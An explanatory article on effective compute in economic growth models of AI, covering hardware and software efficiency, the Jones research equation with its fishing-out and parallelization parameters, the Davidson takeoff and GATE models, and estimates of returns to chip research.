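# Hardware and Software Efficiency in Growth Models of AI: How Research Raises Effective Compute

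## What effective compute is and which models use it

Effective compute is the computing power available for artificial intelligence (AI), adjusted for the quality of the algorithms that run on it. Economists and AI researchers use it in growth models, sets of equations that trace how research spending improves chips and algorithms and how those improvements affect what AI systems can do. Effective compute rises when a chip does twice as many calculations for its price, or when a training method reaches the same result with half the calculations. Because both improvements are measured on one scale, a modeller can compare a dollar spent on chip design with a dollar spent on better algorithms.

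### Operations, chips and algorithms

The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A modern AI system is a neural network, essentially a very long list of numbers called parameters. During training, the developer runs data through the network and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve its outputs. During inference, which means running the finished model, the network computes an answer from a new input. The computation needed for training doesn't grow with use, because the developer can copy the finished parameters any number of times. Inference requires more operations each time the model is used.

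*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), which presents an economic model from the research institute Epoch AI, uses Nvidia's H100 chip as its benchmark for the price of computation. The chip costs roughly $30,000 and can do about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, or 3 × 10^22 a year. That is 10^18 FLOP per year for each dollar, not counting the cost of cooling, networking and electricity. This ratio is hardware efficiency (H), and chip research raises it.

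Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a language model xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Chips in large training runs typically reach only 30–50% of their peak speed, according to Epoch AI's notes on estimation. At 40% of peak speed, a single H100 would have needed about 40,000 years to train Grok 4.

Software efficiency (S) can't be read off a data sheet. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) defines software progress as a leftward shift of the curve on a graph of capability against training compute, which means that developers using a better method reach any given capability with less compute. The size of the shift is the efficiency gain. If the old method needed three times as many operations, each operation under the new method is worth three old ones. The term "software" is loose, since cleaner or better chosen training data also shift the curve.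 Modellers set S to 1 in some base year and count in effective FLOP from then on, so S has the unit "effective FLOP per FLOP".

### The identity in two forms

For the world's AI chips as a whole, *GATE* multiplies the two quantities:

C = S × Q

Q is the compute stock, the number of operations that all installed AI chips could do in a year. C is effective compute, in effective FLOP per year. If the stock is 10^28 FLOP per year and S rises from 1 to 3, effective compute rises from 10^28 to 3 × 10^28 with no new chips. Hardware efficiency, H, is not in the formula because it determines how much capacity a dollar adds to Q when chips are bought. A new unit of effective compute therefore costs 1/(H × S) dollars. At the H100's price and with S at 3, one dollar buys 3 × 10^18 effective FLOP per year.

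The other form describes a single training run. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, writes:

effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

The stock form gives a yearly rate for all chips together, and this one gives a total for one model. Its terms still multiply, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so growth rates add:

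g(effective compute) = g(software) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars spent)

Suppose that within a year algorithms become three times as efficient, chips give 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and the developer doubles the budget. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 3 × 1.4 × 2 = 8.4.

| Factor | Multiple over the year | Growth rate (natural logarithm of the multiple) |
|---|---|---|
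| Software | 3 | 1.10 |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.4 | 0.34 |
| Dollars spent | 2 | 0.69 |
| Effective compute | 8.4 | 2.13 |

The sum holds only for growth rates in this logarithmic sense, which Davidson calls instantaneous. Ordinary percentage increases can't be added this way. In this example, increases of 200%, 40% and 100% sum to 340%, but effective compute rises by 740%. In logarithmic terms, software accounts for about half of the growth, spending for a third, and chips for the rest.

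Spending is a separate factor from both efficiencies, though it is easy to mistake its effects for technical progress. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the compute behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and the cost of training 3.5-fold. Chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. The periods do not quite match, but 3.5 × 1.49 is 5.2, close to the observed growth. On these numbers, about three quarters of the growth in physical compute came from bigger budgets.

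Growth in spending is also limited. Davidson splits spending into the world's total spending on AI computation and the share that goes to the largest training run. He expects that share to triple each year once investors recognize the value of advanced AI, until it reaches a cap. After that, spending on the largest run can grow only as fast as the total, which he guesses will double about every three years. In his rough calculation, before AI helps with research, effective compute in the largest run at first grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year (a factor of five) and then slows to 0.4 (a factor of 2.5).

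### Why modellers let one number stand for capability

A training run has many features besides its size, so using a single quantity to represent what the finished system can do needs justification. The main evidence comes from scaling laws, simple functions that predict a network's performance from a few broad properties, such as the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Jared Kaplan and colleagues introduced them for language models in 2020. They work well enough that *GATE* calls effective compute a "sufficient statistic" for tracking AI capabilities, meaning that a forecaster who knows it gains little from other information. The paper also points to a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1976 that machine vision had 1.6 million times less processing power than the human visual cortex. At the historical pace of chip improvement, that gap would close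 around 2016, roughly when machine vision became good. This is weak evidence because it is only one successful forecast.

The EU AI Act uses unadjusted compute as a rough proxy for risk. Epoch AI notes that the Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Over several years this proxy becomes less accurate, because the same number of operations produces more capability as methods improve. Multiplying compute by S is meant to correct for that. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adopted the adjusted measure in its safety policy in 2023.

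The correction relies on Davidson's strong assumption that some amount of compute, however large, would have been enough to train artificial general intelligence (AGI, here AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional) with 2020 algorithms. Better software then only reduces the amount needed. His median estimate for 2020 algorithms is 10^36 FLOP. Under this assumption, effective compute can serve as a single scale for AI capability. In his best-guess scenario, a model trained with 10^32 effective FLOP can perform 20% of cognitive tasks, and one trained with 10^36 can perform all of them.

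The framework cannot represent a new kind of algorithm that no amount of 2020-style training could match, and it does not treat data as a separate input. Some later work does not use a single axis. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the share of AI research tasks that AI can do from the output it gets per unit of compute. Other forecasters still use effective compute alone as the axis. The AI Futures Model expresses the requirement for an AI that could replace a company's programmers as an amount of effective compute, as *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains.

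### Growth theory before AI

Investors supply the budgets, but H and S rise through research, which the modellers describe with a theory that economists built to explain economic growth. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) starts from the observation that ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Raising the productivity of a million office workers with computers takes a million computers, but somebody needs to write the spreadsheet program only once. Average income therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, which in turn depends on how many people look for new ones.

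Earlier models of research-driven growth implied that a larger research workforce would make productivity grow faster. But in the United States, research effort has risen greatly since the 1930s, while productivity growth has stayed level or declined. The explanation in semi-endogenous growth models is that each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last, so a constant number of researchers yields ever slower growth, and steady growth requires research effort to keep growing. The growth is "endogenous" because it comes from research inside the model, but only "semi" because its long-run pace depends on growth in the population that supplies researchers, which is determined outside the model. Jones (2022), a set of lecture slides also titled *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, lists early models of this type going back to Kenneth Arrow's work of 1962.

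A country can grow faster than its long-run rate for decades. Jones attributes only about 20% of American growth since 1950 to population growth, and the rest to more schooling, better use of talent and a rising share of people in research, none of which can continue forever. AI research is in a similar but extreme phase. Davidson estimates that human labour in AI software research has recently grown by about 20% a year, far faster than population growth could sustain.

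To apply the theory to AI, modellers replace the economy's stock of ideas with H or S and write an equation for how research effort raises each. The theory is not limited to whole economies, and economists had already applied it to single technologies such as computer chips. AI might be an unusual case because, if AI systems can do research, the supply of researchers no longer depends on births, a possibility that Jones raises.

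### The three models

Tom Davidson published the Full Takeoff Model in June 2023 in a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. He built it to estimate takeoff speed, which he defines as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. His best guess is that the second AI needs about four orders of magnitude more effective compute than the first, with a wider range of one to eight. If effective compute grows by an average of half an order of magnitude a year, closing that gap takes eight years. A full simulation, in which AI takes over more of the research as it improves, shortens this to about five years, and the median over many runs with randomly drawn inputs is about three. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* presents three core production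 functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Effective compute is an input to all three, including the two kinds of research that increase it.

Epoch AI released GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, in March 2025. It models how investment, automation and output across the whole economy would develop year by year if a planner divided income between consumption and investment, including investment in chips and research, so as to make people best off over time. Investment raises effective compute, which determines which tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" do them, and part of the extra output flows back into investment. Epoch AI's documentation describes the results as conditional forecasts, not the institute's own expectations. This caution is sensible, because with its default settings the model immediately puts 20% of world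 output into AI development. Epoch AI's announcement, *GATE: Modeling the trajectory of AI and automation* (2025), lists this among the model's unrealistic predictions.

The newest of the three is a theoretical model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), presented in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research. They look for the conditions under which growth keeps accelerating until, in the mathematics, it reaches infinity in finite time, which is called a singularity. They treat the economy as a network in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, while higher output funds more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research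 and 5% automation of other sectors produce a singularity within six years. A related essay, Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, draws on mathematical work by two of the same economists, Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden. It divides AI progress into software, chip technology and chip production. The first two correspond to S and H, and the third to the quantity of chips that money buys.

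## The research equation and its three sources of diminishing returns

The Full Takeoff Model, *GATE* and the innovation-network model all turn research into efficiency with versions of one equation. It comes from Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, who modified an earlier model by the economist Paul Romer to fit the record of industrialized countries. For a technology with efficiency A, Jones's equation is:

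growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A stands for hardware efficiency (H) or software efficiency (S), and I for the research input in a given year. The constant θ (theta) sets how much progress a unit of research brings, and its value depends on the units of measurement. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder progress becomes as efficiency rises. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much a larger research effort speeds up progress at a given moment. Growth rates are again logarithmic.

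Suppose research raises software efficiency, S, by 30% a year when S is 1, β is 0.8 and λ is 1. Once S reaches 2, the same amount of research raises it by only 17% a year, because 2^(−0.8) is 0.57. Getting back to 30% takes 74% more research.

The equation requires A to be measured on a suitable scale. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) recommend a scale on which exponentially growing research should eventually produce exponentially growing efficiency. For the chess program Stockfish, they therefore measured progress by how much less computation the program needs to play equally well.

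Letters and signs differ between papers. *GATE* writes φ (phi) for β, so a positive φ there means that ideas get harder to find. Jones puts the yearly improvement in A, rather than its growth rate, on the left-hand side, and his φ is the exponent on A. Multiplying the equation above by A shows that this φ equals 1 − β. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use an elasticity, the percentage by which yearly improvements rise when efficiency is 1% higher. It also equals 1 − β. Someone who copied a φ of 0.2 from a paper in Jones's notation into *GATE* would be using a β of 0.2 instead of 0.8, which would make research look far more productive than the paper had found.

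### Fishing-out, parallel work and ceilings

The fishing-out effect depends on how far a technology has already advanced. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, and β measures how quickly the remaining ones get harder to find. If λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^β times as much research as the one before. Davidson's estimates imply a β of about 0.2 for chips and 0.8 for software, so each doubling takes 15% more research than the last for chips and 74% more for software. Erdil and colleagues report that the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues put β at about 3.1 for the productivity of the whole American economy, which means each doubling takes almost nine times as much research as the last.

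According to Cunningham and colleagues, evidence from traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, suggests that β is positive. In principle it could be negative, in which case earlier discoveries would help later researchers so much that a constant research staff would produce ever faster growth.

The parallelization penalty depends on how much research goes on at the same time. Economists also call it "stepping on toes", because teams duplicate each other's work or race for the same patent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets λ at 0.75, which means that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 68%. Spreading the same number of researcher-years over a longer period reduces the loss. A hundred researchers working for one year produce 100^0.75, or 32, units of effective research, while ten researchers working for ten years produce 10 × 10^0.75,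 or 56.

In the discussion of *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, a commenter points out that the name "parallelization" suggests a penalty only for concurrent projects, while the Full Takeoff Model applies the exponent λ to all the research done in a period. λ therefore reflects anything that makes the next unit of effort less productive than the average one, such as weaker recruits or badly chosen projects.

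Both exponents appear to matter. Erdil and colleagues cite two reviews that pool published estimates. One found weakly diminishing returns to a larger stock of ideas, which corresponds to fishing-out, and the other found fairly strong diminishing returns to a larger research effort.

In the equation, enough research can always double efficiency again, so neither exponent sets a maximum. Physical and mathematical limits may set one, so *GATE* multiplies the growth rate by a further factor that starts at 1 and falls to 0 as efficiency approaches a maximum. Extra research can make up for fishing-out, but it cannot raise efficiency past this maximum.

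### From yearly effort to accumulated effort

The equation describes a single moment. To find out what it implies over decades, multiply both sides by A^β. The right-hand side is then θ × I^λ, which contains only research. The left-hand side is A^β times the growth rate of A, which equals the rate of change of A^β divided by β. Adding up both sides over time gives:

A^β = A0^β + β × θ × (sum over time of I^λ)

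A0 is initial efficiency, and in continuous time the sum becomes an integral. Apart from the starting term, efficiency is a power of accumulated research effort. The timing of that effort matters only through λ, which makes effort less productive when it is concentrated in fewer periods.

In the software example above, θ is 0.3, β is 0.8 and λ is 1. If the research input stays constant at 1, S^0.8 rises by 0.24 a year. After ten years S is 4.6 and grows at 9% a year. After twenty years it is 9 and grows at 5% a year, and its growth rate keeps falling without ever reaching zero. If the research input grows at 24% a year instead, S continues to grow at exactly 30% a year.

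More generally, when research input grows at a steady rate g, I^λ grows at λ × g, and in the long run so does its accumulated sum. A^β must then grow at the same rate, so A grows at (λ/β) × g. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r, which is the percentage by which efficiency grows in the long run for each 1% of growth in research input. In the example, r is 1/0.8 = 1.25, so 24% growth in research input raises efficiency by 1.25 × 24% = 30%.

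The full version of Davidson's study, the *Takeoff speeds report*, states this rule: "Each time cumulative inputs double, the output metric doubles r times". The rule is exact if λ is 1 and the total includes all the research that led to the present level of efficiency. The term A0^β represents the research done before the starting date, and leaving it out gives wrong answers early on. In the constant-input example, the research counted since the start doubles between the first year and the second, but S goes through only a third of a doubling, not the 1.25 that the rule would give without the earlier research.

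When λ is below 1, efficiency depends on the sum of I^λ, and each doubling of that sum brings 1/β doublings of efficiency, which is more than r. The *Takeoff speeds report* covers this in a footnote by defining r as 1/β and using "effective" inputs, which are already raised to the power λ. With r defined as λ/β, the rule still works for the plain total as long as research grows at a steady exponential rate, but it fails when that rate changes sharply.

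The rule also suggests an easy estimate of r, the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method. It is correct when efficiency and research input both grow exponentially. They consider it good enough for rough calculations, but it can mislead when λ is small.

### Why a burst of money acts slowly

Efficiency depends on accumulated effort, so it responds late to a change in budgets. Davidson guesses that yearly spending on hardware research, which has been growing at about 5%, will grow at 17% once investors recognize the economic potential of AI. The growth rate of cumulative spending would then rise gradually toward 17%.

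Its growth rate, u, is the current year's spending divided by everything spent so far. After a long period of 5% growth, u is also 5%, which means that the total equals twenty years of spending at the current level. From then on the numerator of this fraction grows at 17% and the denominator at u, so the fraction itself grows at the difference between them:

u' = u × (0.17 − u)

Here u' is the change in u per year. Starting from 0.05, u passes 0.10 after a little over seven years. Davidson gives the figure as about eight. With r for chips at about 5, and leaving out both λ and any ceiling, the adjustment looks like this:

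| Years after the change | Yearly spending (start = 1) | Growth of cumulative spending | Growth of chip efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5.0% | 25% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 8.4% | 42% |
| 10 | 5.5 | 11.8% | 59% |
| 15 | 12.8 | 14.3% | 72% |
| 20 | 30.0 | 15.7% | 79% |
| Long run | | 17.0% | 85% |

After ten years, chips are 67 times as efficient as at the start, compared with 12 times if spending had kept growing at 5%. Ignoring the lag and applying the 85% from the first day would give a factor of 4,900.

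A sudden jump in the level of spending works faster. If the budget doubles overnight, u goes from 5% to 10% at once, which saves the seven years. But if the budget then goes back to growing at 5%, the gain in speed fades, and cumulative spending grows at about 7% after ten years and 6% after twenty. Chips end up 2^5, or 32, times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, but their efficiency grows at the same long-run rate as before. If the doubling lasts for only one year, it adds 5% to the accumulated total.

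The Full Takeoff Model includes faster growth in research spending but no one-time jump, and the *Takeoff speeds report* says this may be too conservative. Davidson also doubts that chip research could productively use so much new money at once.

The parallelization penalty lengthens the delay. With λ at 0.5, effective cumulative input grows at 2.5% a year at first and eventually at 8.5%. Its growth rate takes fourteen and a half years to reach 5%, twice as long as the equivalent doubling of u when λ is 1. Fields that have been growing quickly respond sooner because they have less past research relative to current spending. Davidson assumes that growth in spending on AI software research rises from 20% to 25% a year. At 20% growth, the accumulated total equals only five years of current spending, so its growth rate covers half the distance to the new level in about three years, compared with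 almost nine for chip research.

### Researchers or dollars

The research input I can be measured in people or money, and r depends on which is used. Suppose chip research budgets grow 5% a year after inflation while researchers' pay rises 2%. If budgets go mainly on salaries, the number of researchers grows 3% a year. If chip efficiency grows 15% a year, r is 5 when I is measured in researchers and 3 when it is measured in dollars.

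Pay rises with research budgets because it takes years to train a scientist. Using American wage data, Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that a significant part of any increase in government funding goes into higher wages for existing researchers, because most research spending is on salaries and the supply of researchers responds little to pay. The effect was especially strong for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is related to defence. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well research funding works may be 30 to 50% too high. Higher pay also raises costs for firms that receive no government money, which crowds out some of their research. The study is old and does not cover AI, but experienced AI researchers are also scarce, so the same mechanism presumably applies to them.

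Bloom and colleagues divide spending by wages, which solves only part of the problem. Erdil and colleagues note that the researchers a field adds as it grows may be less productive than its average researcher, so even a correct headcount can overstate the growth in research input.

*GATE* measures research input in total dollars. Its documentation suggests a lower λ for users who believe that a shortage of human researchers holds back progress. The size of the adjustment depends on how many more researchers the extra spending brings in. If 1% more spending brings in only 0.6% more researchers, a λ of 0.75 per researcher becomes 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 per dollar, and r falls by the same 40%. The per-dollar λ is the relevant one for the effect of a larger budget. The per-researcher λ better approximates the effect of adding AI systems that do research, since additional copies of a program do not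 bid up salaries, though they do need chips to run on.

Deciding which research to count is harder still. Progress in chess programs could depend on the people who work on the leading programs or on everyone who develops game-playing software. In a young field the narrower group can grow much faster, which makes the estimated r smaller. Modellers often can't tell from the data which measure is right, or even whether research input matters. Erdil and colleagues report that a version of the equation with λ set to zero, in which research effort has no effect, frequently fits about as well as versions that include it, though nobody takes this as evidence that research is useless. The choice of input measure therefore rests mostly on the modeller's judgement.

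### Do exponents from human research apply to AI?

The historical estimates come from periods when people did the research and total effort grew slowly. Modellers may have to extrapolate far beyond those conditions. Research effort grew by about 4% a year between 1930 and 2015, whereas *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a scenario in which effective research effort grows fivefold a year for a decade, starting when AI contributes as much research as people do. With λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, the paper calculates that technology would reach about 50 times its initial level, which would otherwise take more than 300 years.

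That result relies on the equation holding far outside the range of the data. A slightly different formula could fit the past about equally well and behave differently at such speeds. The same paper considers one in which growth is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers, with no fishing-out. A tenfold increase in researchers then adds a fixed amount to the speed of progress, whereas under the power law it always multiplies the speed by 5.6.

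There is a reasonable case for keeping β, because it describes the technology more than the people working on it. An AI system looking for a better training method chooses from the same possible methods as a human researcher. If AI systems are faster or more numerous than human researchers, I is larger. The *Takeoff speeds report* lists several such advantages, including working without sleep and copying the most productive system, and guesses that together they make an AI researcher about 60 times as productive as a human one. A constant factor like this speeds up progress without changing β or λ. The equation has also described progress in computer chips, farming and medicine. Davidson defends it on the grounds that it broadly agrees with the evidence and has no conspicuous flaws, while most of the alternatives seem implausible.

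It is harder to argue that λ will stay the same, because it reflects how researchers organize their work and how scarce they are. AI systems could share results immediately. They might also work faster, and a system that works ten times as fast can do ten years of consecutive steps in one year without the duplicated work that comes from adding researchers. These changes would raise λ. But competing companies would still pursue many of the same ideas in secret, and thousands of copies of one model might make the same mistakes.

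A more serious objection is that research requires large experiments as well as thinking. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that, if it does, a model whose only input is cognitive labour overstates the case for runaway progress. Hardware and software have historically improved at similar speeds, perhaps because better chips let researchers test more ambitious algorithms. If so, some of the progress credited to researchers when r was fitted came from growing computing power, and adding AI researchers to a fixed number of chips would achieve less than r predicts.

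Cunningham and colleagues allow for this possibility by letting the elasticities in their version of the model change over time. An elasticity measured today describes the effect of a small change from today's mix of people, chips and data. If AI labour becomes abundant and the other inputs don't, its effect on progress can shrink. The same happens if AI systems handle most of the research process but lack the judgement to choose good projects, because the remaining human work then limits the whole process.

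It is hard to estimate β and λ separately from past data, because research effort and efficiency have usually risen together. Erdil and colleagues found a correlation of 0.974 between American productivity and the number of researchers, measured on logarithmic scales. Their 67 years of data are therefore worth only about three independent observations for distinguishing β from λ. They estimate β at 5.4 and λ at 1.3, both with wide margins of error. Bloom and colleagues assume that λ is 1 and estimate β at 3.1. The resulting values of r are nevertheless close, at about 0.25 and 0.32 respectively.

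The ratio r alone is enough for a forecast if human research continues to grow at its usual pace, but not if AI changes λ. Davidson's historical figure for software, an r of 1.25, fits both a λ of 1 with a β of 0.8 and a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.4. A hundredfold jump in research effort would at first make progress a hundred times faster in the first case, but only ten times faster in the second. If AI systems then eliminated the parallelization penalty and raised λ to 1, r would stay at 1.25 in the first case and double to 2.5 in the second.

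## Hardware efficiency: what chip research has bought

The evidence on returns to research is better for chips than for software, because records of chip performance go back more than fifty years. Two studies estimate r, the return to research, at about 5, but they measure different outputs and inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Where more computation per dollar comes from

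A chip does arithmetic with transistors, microscopic switches etched into silicon. If engineers halve a transistor's length and width, four fit in the space of one, and each costs a quarter as much if processing the silicon costs no more. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chipmakers have kept up this doubling for half a century, though each round has needed new manufacturing equipment and physics will eventually stop the shrinking.

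Designers can also get more computation from the same number of transistors. A general-purpose processor devotes much of its area to fetching instructions and scheduling them. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip behind most AI, instead has thousands of simple arithmetic units. Recent GPUs also contain circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers in one step, the operation that makes up most of a neural network's computation. The gains from specialisation are limited. For example, if a quarter of a chip's area already does useful arithmetic, a redesign can at most quadruple its speed.

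Neural networks tolerate imprecise arithmetic, so chips can also gain efficiency by using fewer bits (binary digits) for each number. Scientific programs often use 64 bits, while AI developers have moved from 32 to 16, 8 and sometimes 4. A multiplier circuit works like long multiplication, in which two four-digit numbers require sixteen single-digit products and two two-digit numbers require only four. *GATE* accordingly assumes that energy use rises with the square of the number of bits. It puts the limit for conventional chips at about 5 × 10^15 operations per joule with 4-bit numbers and 3 × 10^14 with 16-bit numbers, a sixteenfold difference. Actual gains in speed are smaller, and the H100 runs 8-bit operations only twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Developers can halve the number of bits only twice more after reaching 4, and such coarse numbers can spoil training. Manufacturers that want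 to sell to scientists must also keep some high-precision hardware. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) treats the balance between the needs of scientists and AI developers as a central trade-off in Nvidia's designs.

Fast arithmetic units sit idle when memory delivers numbers too slowly. Manufacturers therefore stack memory chips beside the processor and join several pieces of silicon in one package to work as a single large chip. Training runs typically reach 30–50% of peak speed, so removing all the idle time would double or triple the useful work. But memory has to keep improving just to maintain the same percentage of peak speed, because faster arithmetic units need more numbers per second. Statistics on peak operations per dollar don't count the benefit of better memory, although the buyer pays for the memory.

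One-time gains make it risky to extend past trends. A fourfold gain in a sixteen-year record adds almost 9 percentage points to the average yearly growth rate, so a forecaster who extends the trend for another sixteen years is assuming another fourfold gain. That may be reasonable, because much of the past trend came from ideas that engineers could use only once. The research equation requires researchers to keep finding new techniques at the pace β allows, even if each technique eventually stops producing gains. Low precision is the clearest case of a technique with few steps left.

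### The research effort behind Moore's law

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it took to sustain Moore's law from 1971 to 2014. They treated output growth as constant at a continuous rate of 35% a year, which is a doubling every two years. To measure research input, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, then divided the total by the wages of highly educated workers to get the number of "effective researchers" the money could hire. That number rose 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. The version published in 2020 has the same growth rate.

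If research grew by 6.8% a year and progress didn't speed up, each researcher's contribution must have shrunk by 6.8% a year while density grew by 35%. Dividing 6.8 by 35 gives a β of about 0.2, so with λ at 1, r is about 5. Changing λ has little effect on r. With λ at 0.75, Bloom and colleagues find a yearly decline of 5.1%, which implies a β of about 0.15 and an r that is still about 5.

The result is more sensitive to which research counts. Intel also does research that has nothing to do with packing transistors more tightly, and the share of its patents that concern semiconductors fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. Bloom and colleagues therefore tried several measures, and dividing 35% by the growth of each gives the implied r:

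| Research counted | Increase, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Weighted by share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Same, with less weight on conglomerates | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.3 |
| Broad measure, with less weight on conglomerates | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel only, weighted by patents | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

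The Intel figure is misleading because Intel was three years old in 1971 and accounted for only 0.4% of the research spending in the sample. Without it, r lies between about 4.6 and 7.3.

The study's main weakness is that it assumes the growth in transistor counts instead of measuring it. If they actually grew by 30% a year on average, r would be 4.4. Slower growth would strengthen the study's conclusion that progress is getting harder, but it would make chip research look less productive in forecasts that use r.

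Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the conclusion depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that an idea raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage, which implies that researchers became 18 times less productive. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, researchers became about 64,000 times more productive. The definition affects whether ideas are getting harder to find, but it doesn't affect r, which links efficiency directly to research input.

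Guzey and colleagues' complaints about the input do affect r. They start from the eightfold increase in research, which leaves out research on other products, and halve it to four on the assumption that semiconductor research has spread to uses such as solar cells and sensors. They then guess that the average researcher has become a quarter as productive because the most gifted people went into software, which removes the increase altogether. They present this as hypothetical and find it implausible that the research needed for each doubling stayed constant. The guess about talent also overlaps with a correction Bloom and colleagues had already made, since dividing spending by a standard wage counts a researcher who earns half as much as half a researcher. Still, all these adjustments raise r, which would be about 11 with a fourfold increase in research.

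### Why a field with high returns needs so many more researchers

Chip research has an r of about 5, compared with about 0.32 for the American economy as a whole, even though its research productivity has fallen faster. Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as yearly growth divided by the number of effective researchers. It fell by 6.8% a year for chips and 5.3% a year for the economy.

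The yearly decline is steep because chips have improved so much. At its average growth of about 1.5% a year, the economy's productivity takes 46 years to double, and the next doubling requires almost nine times as much research. Chips go through 23 doublings in the same 46 years. Each doubling needs only 15% more research than the last, but over 23 doublings this compounds to a 25-fold increase. With an r of 5, chips would still have improved by more than 20% a year if chip research had grown only as fast as research in the whole economy, at 4.3% a year.

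Research to improve corn seeds grew faster than chip research, increasing 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, or 7.8% a year. Yet American corn yields only roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. The implied β is 7.2 and r is 0.14. Chips improved more than twenty times as fast as corn yields, although research grew at similar rates in the two fields.

Bloom and colleagues suggest that spending on chip research rises so quickly because nearly every industry uses computers, so better chips are worth the growing cost of finding improvements. Their own figures show research on corn and soybean seeds growing faster than semiconductor research, although they say semiconductor research grew faster than any other in the economy. Cotton is also an exception to their claim that chips have the lowest β of all the cases. When they include research on crop protection, β for cotton is negative, so progress there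 seems to have become easier.

Comparisons between fields also depend on the units used to measure progress. Transistor density rises with the square of the shrinkage in width, so measuring progress by width would give growth of 17.5% a year, a β of 0.4 and an r of 2.5 for the same chips and researchers. Effective compute rises in direct proportion to computation per dollar, so growth models need r for that output.

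### Graphics chips and cumulative spending

Davidson estimated r for that output by fitting the research equation to GPU price-performance, the number of operations per second that a dollar buys, from 2006 to 2022. He used cumulative spending on hardware research as the input and found about five doublings of price-performance for each doubling of that spending. *GATE* quotes his central value as 5.2, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1.

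The main weakness is the short record. Cumulative spending that grows by 5% a year rises only 2.2-fold in sixteen years. The estimate of the gain per doubling therefore rests on slightly more than one doubling, which is too little to show whether returns are falling. By comparison, research input in the Moore's law study doubled more than four times.

The longer record supports Davidson's figure less than the matching values suggest. Bloom and colleagues divide 35% growth in transistors by 6.8% growth in researchers, while Davidson's fit compares about 27% growth in price-performance with about 5% growth in spending. Using price-performance instead of transistor counts, with research input still growing at 6.8%, lowers r to about 4. Measuring research input in dollars instead of researchers would lower r further, because research wages rise over time. An r between 4 and 5 seems a fair central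 value for computation per dollar, though a range of 3 to 7 would be easy to defend.

*GATE* cites Davidson's r of 5.2, but its default settings imply a much lower value. It starts with a λ of 0.4 for human researchers and divides it by 5.2 to get a β of 0.0769. Because a larger budget mostly raises pay, it then multiplies λ by 0.35 to convert it from researchers to dollars. This lowers λ to 0.14 but leaves β unchanged, so r falls to 0.14/0.0769, or 1.8. Davidson's estimate was already in dollars, so the conversion seems to count the effect of wages twice.

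The difference shows up slowly because *GATE* sets the constant θ so that hardware efficiency initially grows at the observed 27.5% a year. If research spending grows by 5% a year and we ignore any ceiling on efficiency, efficiency growth falls to about 24% a year after ten years and toward 9% in the long run. Keeping it at 27.5% would require spending to grow by 15% a year, compared with 5.3% if r were 5.2.

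### How fast chips are improving now

Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* covers 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Their operations per second per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, a continuous growth rate of 28% a year. Most of these GPUs were never popular with AI developers. Among 26 GPUs that researchers used for machine learning, the doubling time was 2.07 years, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.54 to 3.13 years, so the difference could be due to chance. Small samples of machine learning chips are a general problem. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* has data on 1,948 general GPUs but only 47 chips used in notable machine learning experiments.

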